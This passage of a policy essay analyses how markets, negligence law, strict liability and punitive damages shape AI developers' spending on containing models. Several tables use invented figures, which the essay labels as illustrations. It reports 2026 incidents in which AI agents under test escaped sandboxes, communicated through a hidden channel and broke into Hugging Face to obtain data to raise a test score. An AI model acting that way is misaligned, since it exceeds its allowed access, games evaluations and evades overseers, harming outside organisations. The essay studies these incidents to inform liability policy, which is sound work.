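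The easiest evidence for outsiders to get is the timing of a developer's spending. If a developer underspends because it misjudges a danger, it should spend more as soon as it learns of the danger, but if the cause is weak incentives, it should wait until the danger harms it. The record before July mostly fits weak incentives. OpenAI received the employees' emails and saw forbidden internet access in May, but it changed little until its own service failed. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could break out of a sandbox, but it did not search its other tests for escapes until OpenAI's became a scandal.

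The record since July is more favourable to the developers. OpenAI tightened its controls partly because of what it had learned about Astra, which had not harmed anyone. In late November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, and Ortutay reported that Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. But by then every developer had seen how much trouble an escape could bring, so these decisions could reflect either better knowledge or a greater fear of loss. A better test would be how a developer acted when it knew of harm to outsiders and the public did not. Google was in that position from July until a newspaper asked about its three cases, so a record of what it changed during that time would be unusually good evidence.

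## How much of the cost of a failure falls on the developer

The two views differ mainly over how much of the cost of an escape the developer bears. If it bears nearly all of the cost, a developer that looks after its own interests will also protect strangers fairly well. Investors can impose some of the cost by valuing the company less, and customers can do so by leaving. Courts and governments can impose more by making the company pay.

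### What a breach does to a share price

Economists usually use an event study to measure how much a failure lowers a company's market value. They estimate how much the company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market around the announcement, and attribute the remaining change to the news. The result includes every consequence investors expect, such as lost customers and lawsuits.

*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) covers 66 breaches announced between 1996 and 2001. The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, or about $1.65 billion each. The same percentage of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be about $18 billion, which would justify a very large containment budget. But this estimate may be too high. Most of the breaches happened during the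 dot-com boom and its collapse, when investors were unusually nervous about internet companies, and smaller firms lost a larger share of their value than big ones.

*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examines attacks on American listed companies between 2005 and 2017. When attackers took customers' financial information, the company's shares fell about 1% over three days. Shareholders lost far more than the attack's direct expenses, so investors evidently expected lasting damage to the business. When attackers took no such information, the share price barely changed.

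Direct costs look smaller still. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of RAND drew on a database of more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the firm less than $200,000, which was about 0.4% of its annual revenue and roughly its annual spending on computer security. A few incidents cost far more, so the average was much higher. Romanosky counted expenses such as investigations and legal claims, whereas a share price also reflects sales that investors expect the company to lose later.

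On these figures, a firm can afford an ordinary breach, although 1% of a frontier developer's value is still a lot of money.

### Why harm to strangers may cost less

Almost all of this evidence concerns firms that lost their own or their customers' data. Shoppers can leave a retailer that loses their card numbers, and investors know this. Most victims of an escape cannot punish the developer in this way. The attacks in Kamiya and colleagues' study that most resemble an escape are those in which no customer lost financial information, and these had little effect on share prices.

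The comparison may also understate how much a developer would lose. People may judge a developer whose model breaks into another company more harshly than they judge a company that suffers a break-in, because the developer caused the harm and a company that is broken into is partly a victim.

Research on other kinds of misconduct deals more directly with harm to strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined companies that broke environmental law. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Investors apparently expected customers to keep buying from a polluter.

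Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, a study of firms punished by British financial regulators. Firms that had wronged their customers or investors lost far more in market value than they were fined, while announcements of wrongs to third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on share prices. The average loss across all cases was almost nine times the fine, but using that average to estimate a penalty would be badly misleading without considering who was harmed.

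These two studies are a better guide to escapes than the breach studies, although both concern other industries. A factory that pollutes a river can still make good steel, but customers can learn something about the product from an escape. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July intrusion, was already available to them. A customer who thinks the model might misbehave in its own systems has a reason to leave, even if it doesn't care about Hugging Face. The market's penalty for an escape is therefore probably smaller than for losing customers' data, but larger than for pollution.

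A developer that sells cyber defence tools, as OpenAI does, may even recover some of the loss. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that companies selling security technology gained an average of 1.36% in market value when another firm announced a breach, because investors expected demand for protection to rise.

### What investors and customers did after July

OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held in July, so there was no daily share price to measure investors' reaction to the escapes. OpenAI's revenue grew that month, but this is weak evidence that customers did not mind, since those with yearly contracts could not easily have left by the end of July.

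Any later fall in OpenAI's valuation would also be hard to attribute to the escape, because investors had many other reasons to worry about the company's legal risks. In June, 42 state attorneys general were already investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). By November, at least eight states were suing it over harm from its chatbot (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

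Google and Meta have share prices, but both companies earn most of their money from advertising, and their shares often move by 1% in a day for no obvious reason. Event studies reduce this noise by averaging over many companies. Four developers are too few for this, so how much an escape would lower a developer's market value remains unknown.

The best-documented loss to a developer is still the research delay that OpenAI accepted after July, perhaps partly to avoid a heavier penalty from customers, courts or regulators. A share listing would add some pressure, because listed companies must tell investors about serious legal risks. *When AI goes rogue*, an August legal Q&A from the Independent Tribune, notes that shareholders may sue if a breach lowers the share price. But such a suit compensates shareholders only for their own losses, which may be far smaller than the harm to outsiders or,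 in a small escape, much larger.

### Negligence and reasonable care

If the market penalises harm to strangers only weakly, developers' incentive to prevent it has to come mainly from the law. American developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). They owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom they have no contract. A developer that fails in this duty is negligent and may have to pay for the harm.

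In one of the article's hypothetical cases, which resembles the events of 2026, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and damages property. Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought a court could plausibly hold the developer liable under existing law.

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and then sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Under this test, an owner is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

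As a hypothetical example, suppose that monitoring a hacking test would cost $2 million and cut the chance of an escape from 15% to 5%, and that an escape would do $50 million of harm. The monitoring would prevent $5 million of expected harm, which is more than it would cost, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under Hand's test, no matter who suffered the harm. The test therefore corrects the externality in principle, because a developer that expects courts to apply it accurately will count strangers' losses along with its own.

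Courts rarely have figures like these, so they rely on other evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as a strong sign of negligence. Joshua Saxe's view that OpenAI's testing was normal would therefore help OpenAI in court, while Zack Korman's view that monitoring was common would help a victim. If every developer is equally lax, a court may accept that as reasonable, although judges can also find a whole industry careless.

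A victim must normally also show that the harm was foreseeable. This may be easier for the next victim than for Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that another organisation in the same position would struggle to plead ignorance. OpenAI's own claim of ignorance is also weak, given its warning in December 2025 and the emails from its two employees.

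Some activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, carry strict liability, which means that whoever undertakes them pays for the harm however careful they were. Testing a model that can attack computers by itself might conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they saw AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Without strict liability, a victim would have to prove negligence using records that the developer holds.

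Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, was more hopeful that victims could prove fault. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A victim could similarly argue that a model under test would not get into someone else's database unless someone had been careless. This argument is strong if the developer left an internet connection open by mistake, but weaker if the model exploited a flaw that nobody knew about.

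### Losses that are only financial

The duty of care is much narrower when a victim loses money but suffers no injury or damage to property. For example, after a large gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents left their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. In 2019 California's Supreme Court decided that the businesses could not recover this lost income by suing the gas company for negligence. The judges worried that otherwise there would be no clear limit on how many people could claim.

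An escape causes many losses of this kind, including much of the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up. Hugging Face can argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its machines, but courts have not settled when altering a computer that still works counts as damage. Users who spent an hour replacing their access tokens would have a much weaker claim, and a business that lost sales because a service it relied on was down would probably have none.

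### The need to prove intent

Hacking laws cover these financial losses better. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of an intrusion sue for the cost of investigating it and restoring the affected systems. California's computer-access law also lets a victim recover what it reasonably spent checking for damage.

But these laws were written for human intruders, and they require a guilty state of mind. The federal act covers intentional access, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program caused the intrusion, according to law firms cited by the Independent Tribune. In the closest recent ruling, in August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken the act. That ruling offers little guidance on this question because the agents were acting for human customers. The act also rules out private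 claims over negligent software design, so a victim cannot use it to sue merely because a sandbox was badly built.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and that it is unclear whether carelessly releasing a dangerous system is an offence.

A company in Hugging Face's position can sue for negligence without proving intent, but it may not recover purely financial losses. It can instead sue under a hacking law that covers those losses, but then it has to prove what someone at the developer knew or intended. Nobody has accused OpenAI's staff of wanting their models to attack Hugging Face.

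### California's AB 316 and the new European directive

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A developer can still argue that its own conduct did not lead to the injury, or that someone else shares the blame.

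The law helps plaintiffs most in negligence cases. Without it, a developer might have argued that the agents' independent choices broke the causal link between its mistake and the victim's loss. But a plaintiff still has to prove any claim that someone was careless or that a person at the company knowingly caused an intrusion.

The European Union's new product liability directive does less to make developers bear the cost of a failure than its terms suggest. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence.

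Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face would get nothing from it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of data, but not for property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Even an individual harmed by an escape might have no claim, because a model that has never left the developer's testing programme has probably not been put on the market. The directive gives developers more reason to make their products safe for European consumers, but hardly any more reason to contain their tests.

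### Legal action after the escapes

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue OpenAI, though he feared that attacks by agents whose creators were not accountable for them would spread. Neither he nor the company has fully explained the choice not to sue. A lawsuit would have been expensive and its outcome uncertain, and OpenAI was by then helping Hugging Face.

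State governments and a nonprofit acted instead.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | OpenAI to keep relevant documents and stop similar tests until it could show they were under control |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Documents, under a subpoena |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | A court order against unauthorised access and unfair business practices |
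| 1 October | California's attorney general | Answers to a subpoena, which he made public that day |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

In a letter dated 3 August, 15 officials told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They listed eleven kinds of document for OpenAI to keep, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. These documents could show what OpenAI knew before July, which a plaintiff would need to prove. The officials also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

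Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced one too, as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

LASST's suit tests the knowledge requirement. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Nothing in the published record shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. Wilful blindness is easier to argue, because staff had seen forbidden internet access and carried on testing. But the responders in June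 had traced only internal activity and may honestly have believed that nothing had got out. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST also argues that making others bear the harm from unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice. It points to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The economic argument is sound, since a developer that skimps on containment leaves others to buy more protection, but it is less clear that a court will find this unlawful. LASST claims that it had to divert its own staff and money to the incident, and it seeks an order changing OpenAI's behaviour, so even complete success would not make OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's losses.

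California's case is the most serious so far. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. That claim suits harm spread over many people, because the state does not have to find a single victim whose loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit. He also objects to making governments, businesses and members of the public bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments.

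OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out his company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point about fairness, since every action in the table concerns OpenAI although three other developers had acknowledged escapes. His argument does little to defend the testing, but the pattern of actions suggests that a developer's legal risk depends partly on how much publicity its escape receives.

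The amount OpenAI might have to pay is very uncertain. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts decide what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 such cases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californian customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

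Public nuisance cases can also end in large payments, but they can take many years. Several Californian cities and counties used the doctrine against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. The most damaging outcome for OpenAI might be an order restricting its research. The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

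### How the expected bill shrinks

A developer deciding how much to spend on containment has to consider how likely it is to pay for the harm an escape causes. For it to bear the full loss, someone must notice the harm and trace it to the developer, a victim must sue, the victim must win or obtain a settlement, and the payment must cover the loss. The table applies these steps to $300 million of harm to outsiders. The percentages are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

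| Step | Invented chance or share | Expected payment left, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 150 |
| Someone traces it to the developer | 70% | 105 |
| The victim sues | 40% | 42 |
| The victim wins or settles | 50% | 21 |
| The payment covers the loss | 80% | 16.8 |

The developer can expect to pay for only 5.6% of the harm it causes, even though none of these percentages looks especially low. The events of 2026 show that a claim can fail at each of the first three steps. Two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. Hugging Face could not at first tell whose models had broken in, and it later chose not to sue.

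Investigators later had similar trouble getting information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office of Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. If a state with subpoena power struggles to get a full list of incidents, a private victim will probably struggle more.

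The small expected payment raises the developer's spending only slightly. In the earlier invented example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, adding an expected legal bill of $16.8 million raises containment spending from $12.4 million to about $14.2 million, still far below the $34.7 million that would be best for everyone.

Improving one step would still leave the developer paying for little of the harm. If every victim that sued were certain to win, the expected payment would double to $33.6 million, only 11% of the harm. AB 316 makes it easier to win, but it does not help victims notice an intrusion or encourage them to sue.

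Court delays further reduce the developer's cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. For a company that expects a 10% annual return on its money, a dollar payable in ten years costs less than 40 cents today, unless the court adds interest.

The calculation leaves out some losses that would lead a developer to spend more on containment. A developer has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, and its executives lose time to questioning. Governments can also sue when victims do not. If every escape of this size carried an additional 20% chance of a $200 million penalty, the expected bill would rise by $40 million, more than twice the amount from the victims' own claims, and the developer would spend about $18 million on containment. California's suit may therefore affect developers' incentives more than anything Hugging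 Face could have done, if developers expect other states to follow. They may not expect this for an escape that the press doesn't report.

### Harm larger than the firm

Even a perfect court could not collect more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed how people behave when they might cause more harm than they can pay for. A company in this position treats a disaster that causes ten times as much harm as it can pay for like one that it could just barely pay for, because it can lose only what it owns in either case.

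Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion, and its model could do $50 billion of harm if it escaped. The developer would have to pay for any harm, even if it had been careful. The table shows its choices, with spending and costs in millions of dollars. The costs include containment spending and the average loss from escapes.

| Containment spending | Chance of an escape | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone |
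|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 19 | 259 |
| 49 | 0.1% | 51 | 99 |
| 99 | 0.05% | 100 | 124 |

The developer does best by spending $9 million, although $49 million would be best for society as a whole. At $9 million, a disaster is five times as likely as it would be at $49 million. The developer would spend the same amount if the possible harm were $500 billion, because it would still have only $2 billion to lose.

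Shavell found that negligence law can handle this problem better than strict liability, within limits. Suppose that courts required $49 million of containment and excused any developer that had spent it. A developer that complied would owe nothing after a failure, so it would gain more from taking care than it would under strict liability. With the numbers above, a developer would choose to comply if it were worth more than about $12.5 billion, which is only a quarter of the harm. The developer worth $2 billion would still spend $9 million, because that spending and its expected liability total $19 million, less than the $49 million needed to comply. The result also depends on courts knowing how much containment to require and being able to check what the developer spent.

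The largest developers can easily pay for the escapes that have happened so far. But their valuations are based on expected future profits, so much of that value could disappear after a disaster, before any court reaches a verdict. If an escape shut down hospitals or a power grid, the developer might lose its customers and its licence to operate just as the claims arrived. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or undesirable.

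Smaller companies reach the limit of what they can pay sooner. A contractor that runs hacking tests for several developers may be worth a small fraction of what its clients are worth, yet the models it tests are just as dangerous. If a contract makes the contractor responsible for isolating the models, the developer may feel less need to check the contractor's work, even though the contractor cannot pay for the damage from a serious failure. Victims can still try to sue the developer, which gives it some reason to keep checking.

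The developer's share of the cost probably falls as escapes get worse. In July, OpenAI may have borne most of the cost through lost research time, even though nobody had made it pay compensation. If an escape did $50 billion of harm, a developer worth $2 billion could bear no more than 4% of the harm.

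## Whether shifting liability to developers would raise spending

Developers can expect to pay for only a small part of the harm that an escape does to strangers, so an obvious remedy is to make them pay for more of it. Some legal scholars would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove, while others prefer strict liability, which would make developers pay no matter how careful they had been.

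### What each rule makes a developer weigh

Learned Hand's formula for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier invented example, the formula required $2 million of monitoring, which cut the chance of a $50 million escape from 15% to 5%. Suppose the developer could also spend another $4 million to move the test to separate machines, which would cut the chance from 5% to 1%. That would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so a court applying the formula would not require it.

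Under strict liability, the developer makes this comparison itself. It would pay for monitoring, which saves it $5 million in expected damages, but not for separate machines, which would save it only $2 million. If courts judge accurately, both rules lead to the same precautions. But the harm that monitoring does not prevent, which averages $2.5 million, falls on victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

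The liability rule affects whether the developer runs the test at all. If all the harm falls on outsiders, the monitored test costs the developer $2 million under negligence and $4.5 million under strict liability. A test worth $3 million to the developer would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. If nobody else benefits from the test, strict liability gives the better result, because the total cost of $4.5 million exceeds the test's $3 million value. But if the results also led to safeguards worth $4 million to the public, the test would be worth $7 million in total, and strict liability would still prevent it.

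Ketan Ramakrishnan makes the risk of losing such benefits central to his defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that negligence law lets courts consider benefits that a developer provides to others but cannot charge for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that governments pay for those benefits directly, through grants and prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on others. Weil has the better argument on containment, because the public gains from learning what a model can do but not from the model reaching other people's computers. Ramakrishnan's point is stronger for the release of a model, because the same abilities can then help both attackers and defenders.

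Weil also argues that only strict liability rewards a developer for finding new precautions, since reasonable care requires only established ones. The July intrusion supports his argument. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software made its models far less likely to attack infrastructure. Before July, a court would probably not have called a developer careless for running a hacking test without them, but a developer that expected to pay for every escape would still have had a reason to try them.

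In a later manuscript, Weil adds that negligence law examines how carefully someone carries out an activity, but not whether they should have undertaken it at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. An American court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, a judge wrote that people should not play on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. A jury could similarly decide that a careful developer would not have run a hacking test on a network it could not secure.

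### Proposals for strict liability

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants courts to treat advanced AI as they treat blasting with dynamite. Builders need dynamite for tunnels, but debris can land somewhere unexpected however careful they are, so the law makes them pay for any damage. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that developers describe their own models similarly, as increasingly good at hacking and impossible to restrain completely. He would let a victim collect its full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. Juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

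Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten injury or property damage, so they would have to extend it to cover data theft and financial loss. Ramakrishnan adds that it is hard to decide which models the rule should cover. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may seem abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear how a court should treat one that can find flaws in complicated software. He thinks a court could decide only by weighing risks and benefits, as it already does under negligence.

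Weil's proposal addresses disasters too large for any developer to pay for. He would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked such a disaster. In his hypothetical example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial that does each of them $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which would be split among the victims as another $20 million each.

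According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The award in the simple example would be too small to achieve this, because the developer pays only if the smaller accident happens. If such an accident followed only 5% of equally dangerous decisions, the award would have to be $40 billion to make the developer bear the full risk. Few companies could pay that, so limited assets would again be a problem.

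Weil acknowledges that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. His proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, and on developers responding with measures that also make the catastrophe less likely. He admits that it is hard to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, but points out that a regulator would have to make a similar estimate with less evidence.

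Another proposal, which its supporters call no-fault liability, would treat anything a model does as the act of the company running it. If the law required intent, a court would ask whether the model had intended the act, even if nobody at the company had. This would remove the main obstacle to suing under hacking laws for companies in Hugging Face's position. The lawsuit by the nonprofit LASST already takes a similar approach by alleging that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, as Lotz reported.

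The proposal would extend to criminal liability, which is harder to justify. An owner whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops may have to pay for the damage, but has not committed the crime of trespass. The legal scholar Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case over an AI attack would succeed under current law, because the company would have to have been at least reckless (Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026)). Jurors may also struggle to decide what a model intended. Ordinary strict liability would make the company pay without raising that question.

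### Making negligence easier to prove

Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, but he told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. This pressure could build gradually, because courts look at what other companies do. Now that OpenAI requires monitoring for hacking tests, a competitor that runs such tests without monitoring will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

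Ramakrishnan gives two further reasons to keep negligence. First, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice will help protect them in court, which matters less if the company must pay however careful it was. Second, victims must investigate a company's conduct to prove negligence, which can expose embarrassing facts. In an earlier case over a teenager's suicide, for example, the family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A company that fears such publicity may take more care than the likely damages alone would justify.

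But investigations are expensive, and many of the experts who could explain the evidence have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong for a human, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it had been careful.

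The doctrine would suit escapes better than American product liability, which would probably not cover a model that escaped from an internal test. The new European directive probably would not either, but negligence law does not exclude such cases.

### Hugging Face under each proposal

The July intrusion shows how differently the proposals would work. The table uses invented figures of $5 million for Hugging Face's clean-up and 0.01% for a court's estimate of the chance of the tests causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

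| Proposal | Who would pay | How much | What it would reward most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porcaro: advanced AI as ultrahazardous | OpenAI, or possibly a company hosting its computers | $5 million, if the rule covered financial loss | Any precaution worth its cost, or a less dangerous test |
| Weil: strict liability with punitive damages | OpenAI | $105 million | Stopping a run when its behaviour is unexplained |
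| No-fault liability | OpenAI | $5 million, plus any criminal fine | Containment, and training models not to break the law |
| Ramakrishnan: malfunction doctrine | OpenAI, unless a jury found it had been careful | $5 million or nothing | Monitoring and other precautions that a jury can understand |

Five million dollars is negligible for a company valued at $852 billion. If OpenAI's staff had known in June how much harm the agents would do to Hugging Face, having to pay for it would hardly have persuaded them to stop the test. But they could not have known, and some possible escapes would have been far more harmful. Liability raises spending only if a developer considers the full range of harm it might have to pay for.

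Weil's punitive damages would be large enough to get executives' attention, but their size depends heavily on the court's guess at the chance of catastrophe. A chance of 0.001% would add $10 million to the award, while 0.1% would add $1 billion. The facts of the intrusion could support either estimate. LASST says in its complaint that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It also says the agents were seeking data to improve their score on a test, which is a much narrower goal than causing a disaster. Weil would probably reply that OpenAI could not have known in advance that the agents' goal would be so narrow.

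Negligence liability would encourage monitoring more clearly than any other precaution. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any frontier developer would not monitor its models constantly. A victim normally has to prove both that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. OpenAI has made causation easier to prove, though not certain, by estimating that its current monitors would have caught the agents before the breach.

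Hugging Face might recover little money under the malfunction doctrine alone, because the doctrine does not change the rules on financial loss. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend a lot to understand the threat and protect itself. He finds that negligence law currently offers no remedy, and suggests that courts create a new duty based on the federal hacking law. For containment, that new duty could matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

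None of the proposals works unless someone sues. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to sue a frontier developer. Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power and a complete record of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over such records. In September, Nusca (2026), in *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia can easily afford a lawsuit, but it sells chips to OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to avoid one.

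In the earlier invented example, with an expected legal bill of $16.8 million, the developer spent about $14.2 million on containment, when $34.7 million would have been best for everyone. If strict liability made every lawsuit succeed, spending would rise to about $15.8 million. If every victim that traced the harm to the developer also sued, spending would reach about $20.3 million. Persuading victims to sue could therefore raise spending more than strict liability would. Large punitive damages might help by making a lawsuit worth the trouble.

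### What victims could do for themselves

Victims can also prevent harm, and a rule that always compensates them gives them less reason to try. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations spend little on security because they do not expect anyone to attack them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such organisations tend to spend much more after an attack succeeds. Hugging Face improved its alerts after the intrusion, so a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

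Courts can preserve victims' incentive to take care by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims. A negligence rule also preserves it, because victims bear their own losses whenever the developer took reasonable care.

This objection to strict liability is fairly weak for escapes. Most organisations face a far greater threat from criminals, who will not compensate them, so they would still need good security even if developers paid for all the harm from escapes. Developers can also often prevent an escape more cheaply than other organisations can defend against it. With invented numbers, monitoring a test might cost $2 million, while 100,000 organisations each spending an extra $1,000 on defence would spend $100 million. Installing updates promptly also cannot stop an attack that uses a previously unknown flaw, as the July intrusion did.

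### Larger penalties can reward concealment

Because victims often do not notice an escape or cannot tell who caused it, economists sometimes recommend damages larger than the harm. If a developer pays for only one escape in seven, for example, it should pay seven times the harm when it does pay. But larger damages also make it more expensive for a developer to admit an escape that nobody else has discovered.

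Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious problems with liability. A company can use an investigation of its risks to show that it was careful, but the investigation also creates evidence that it knew about a danger. Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness matters less, but evidence that the company caused harm is more damaging, since that may be all a victim needs. This is a particular concern for escapes, because Anthropic learned of its incidents only by searching its own records.

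An example with invented numbers shows how the rules might affect such a search. Suppose the search is worth $3 million to a developer, after its cost, because it reveals faults to fix. There is a 10% chance that the records contain evidence of an escape that did $10 million of harm. If the developer discloses the escape, it has to pay damages. If it says nothing, there is a 14% chance that the victim will find out and win in court. The table shows the developer's average gain or loss in millions of dollars.

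| Damages | Search and disclose | Search and say nothing | Do not search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the harm | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| Ten times the harm | −7.0 | +1.6 | −1.4 |
| Equal to the harm if disclosed, ten times if not | +2.0 | +1.6 | −1.4 |

Only the last rule makes disclosure the developer's best choice. Multiplying damages in every case makes disclosure much worse for the developer. Under that rule, if the developer feared that its staff would reveal anything they found, it would do best not to search at all.

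Ramakrishnan suggests something close to the last rule, with additional damages for developers that fail to look for harm or fail to disclose it. He would also consider penalties for those that do not hire independent investigators. But he doubts that any such change can fully correct the incentive to avoid finding harm, and concludes that the law must also require precautions in advance. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because dangerous abilities had not yet appeared.

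### Late payments and smaller developers

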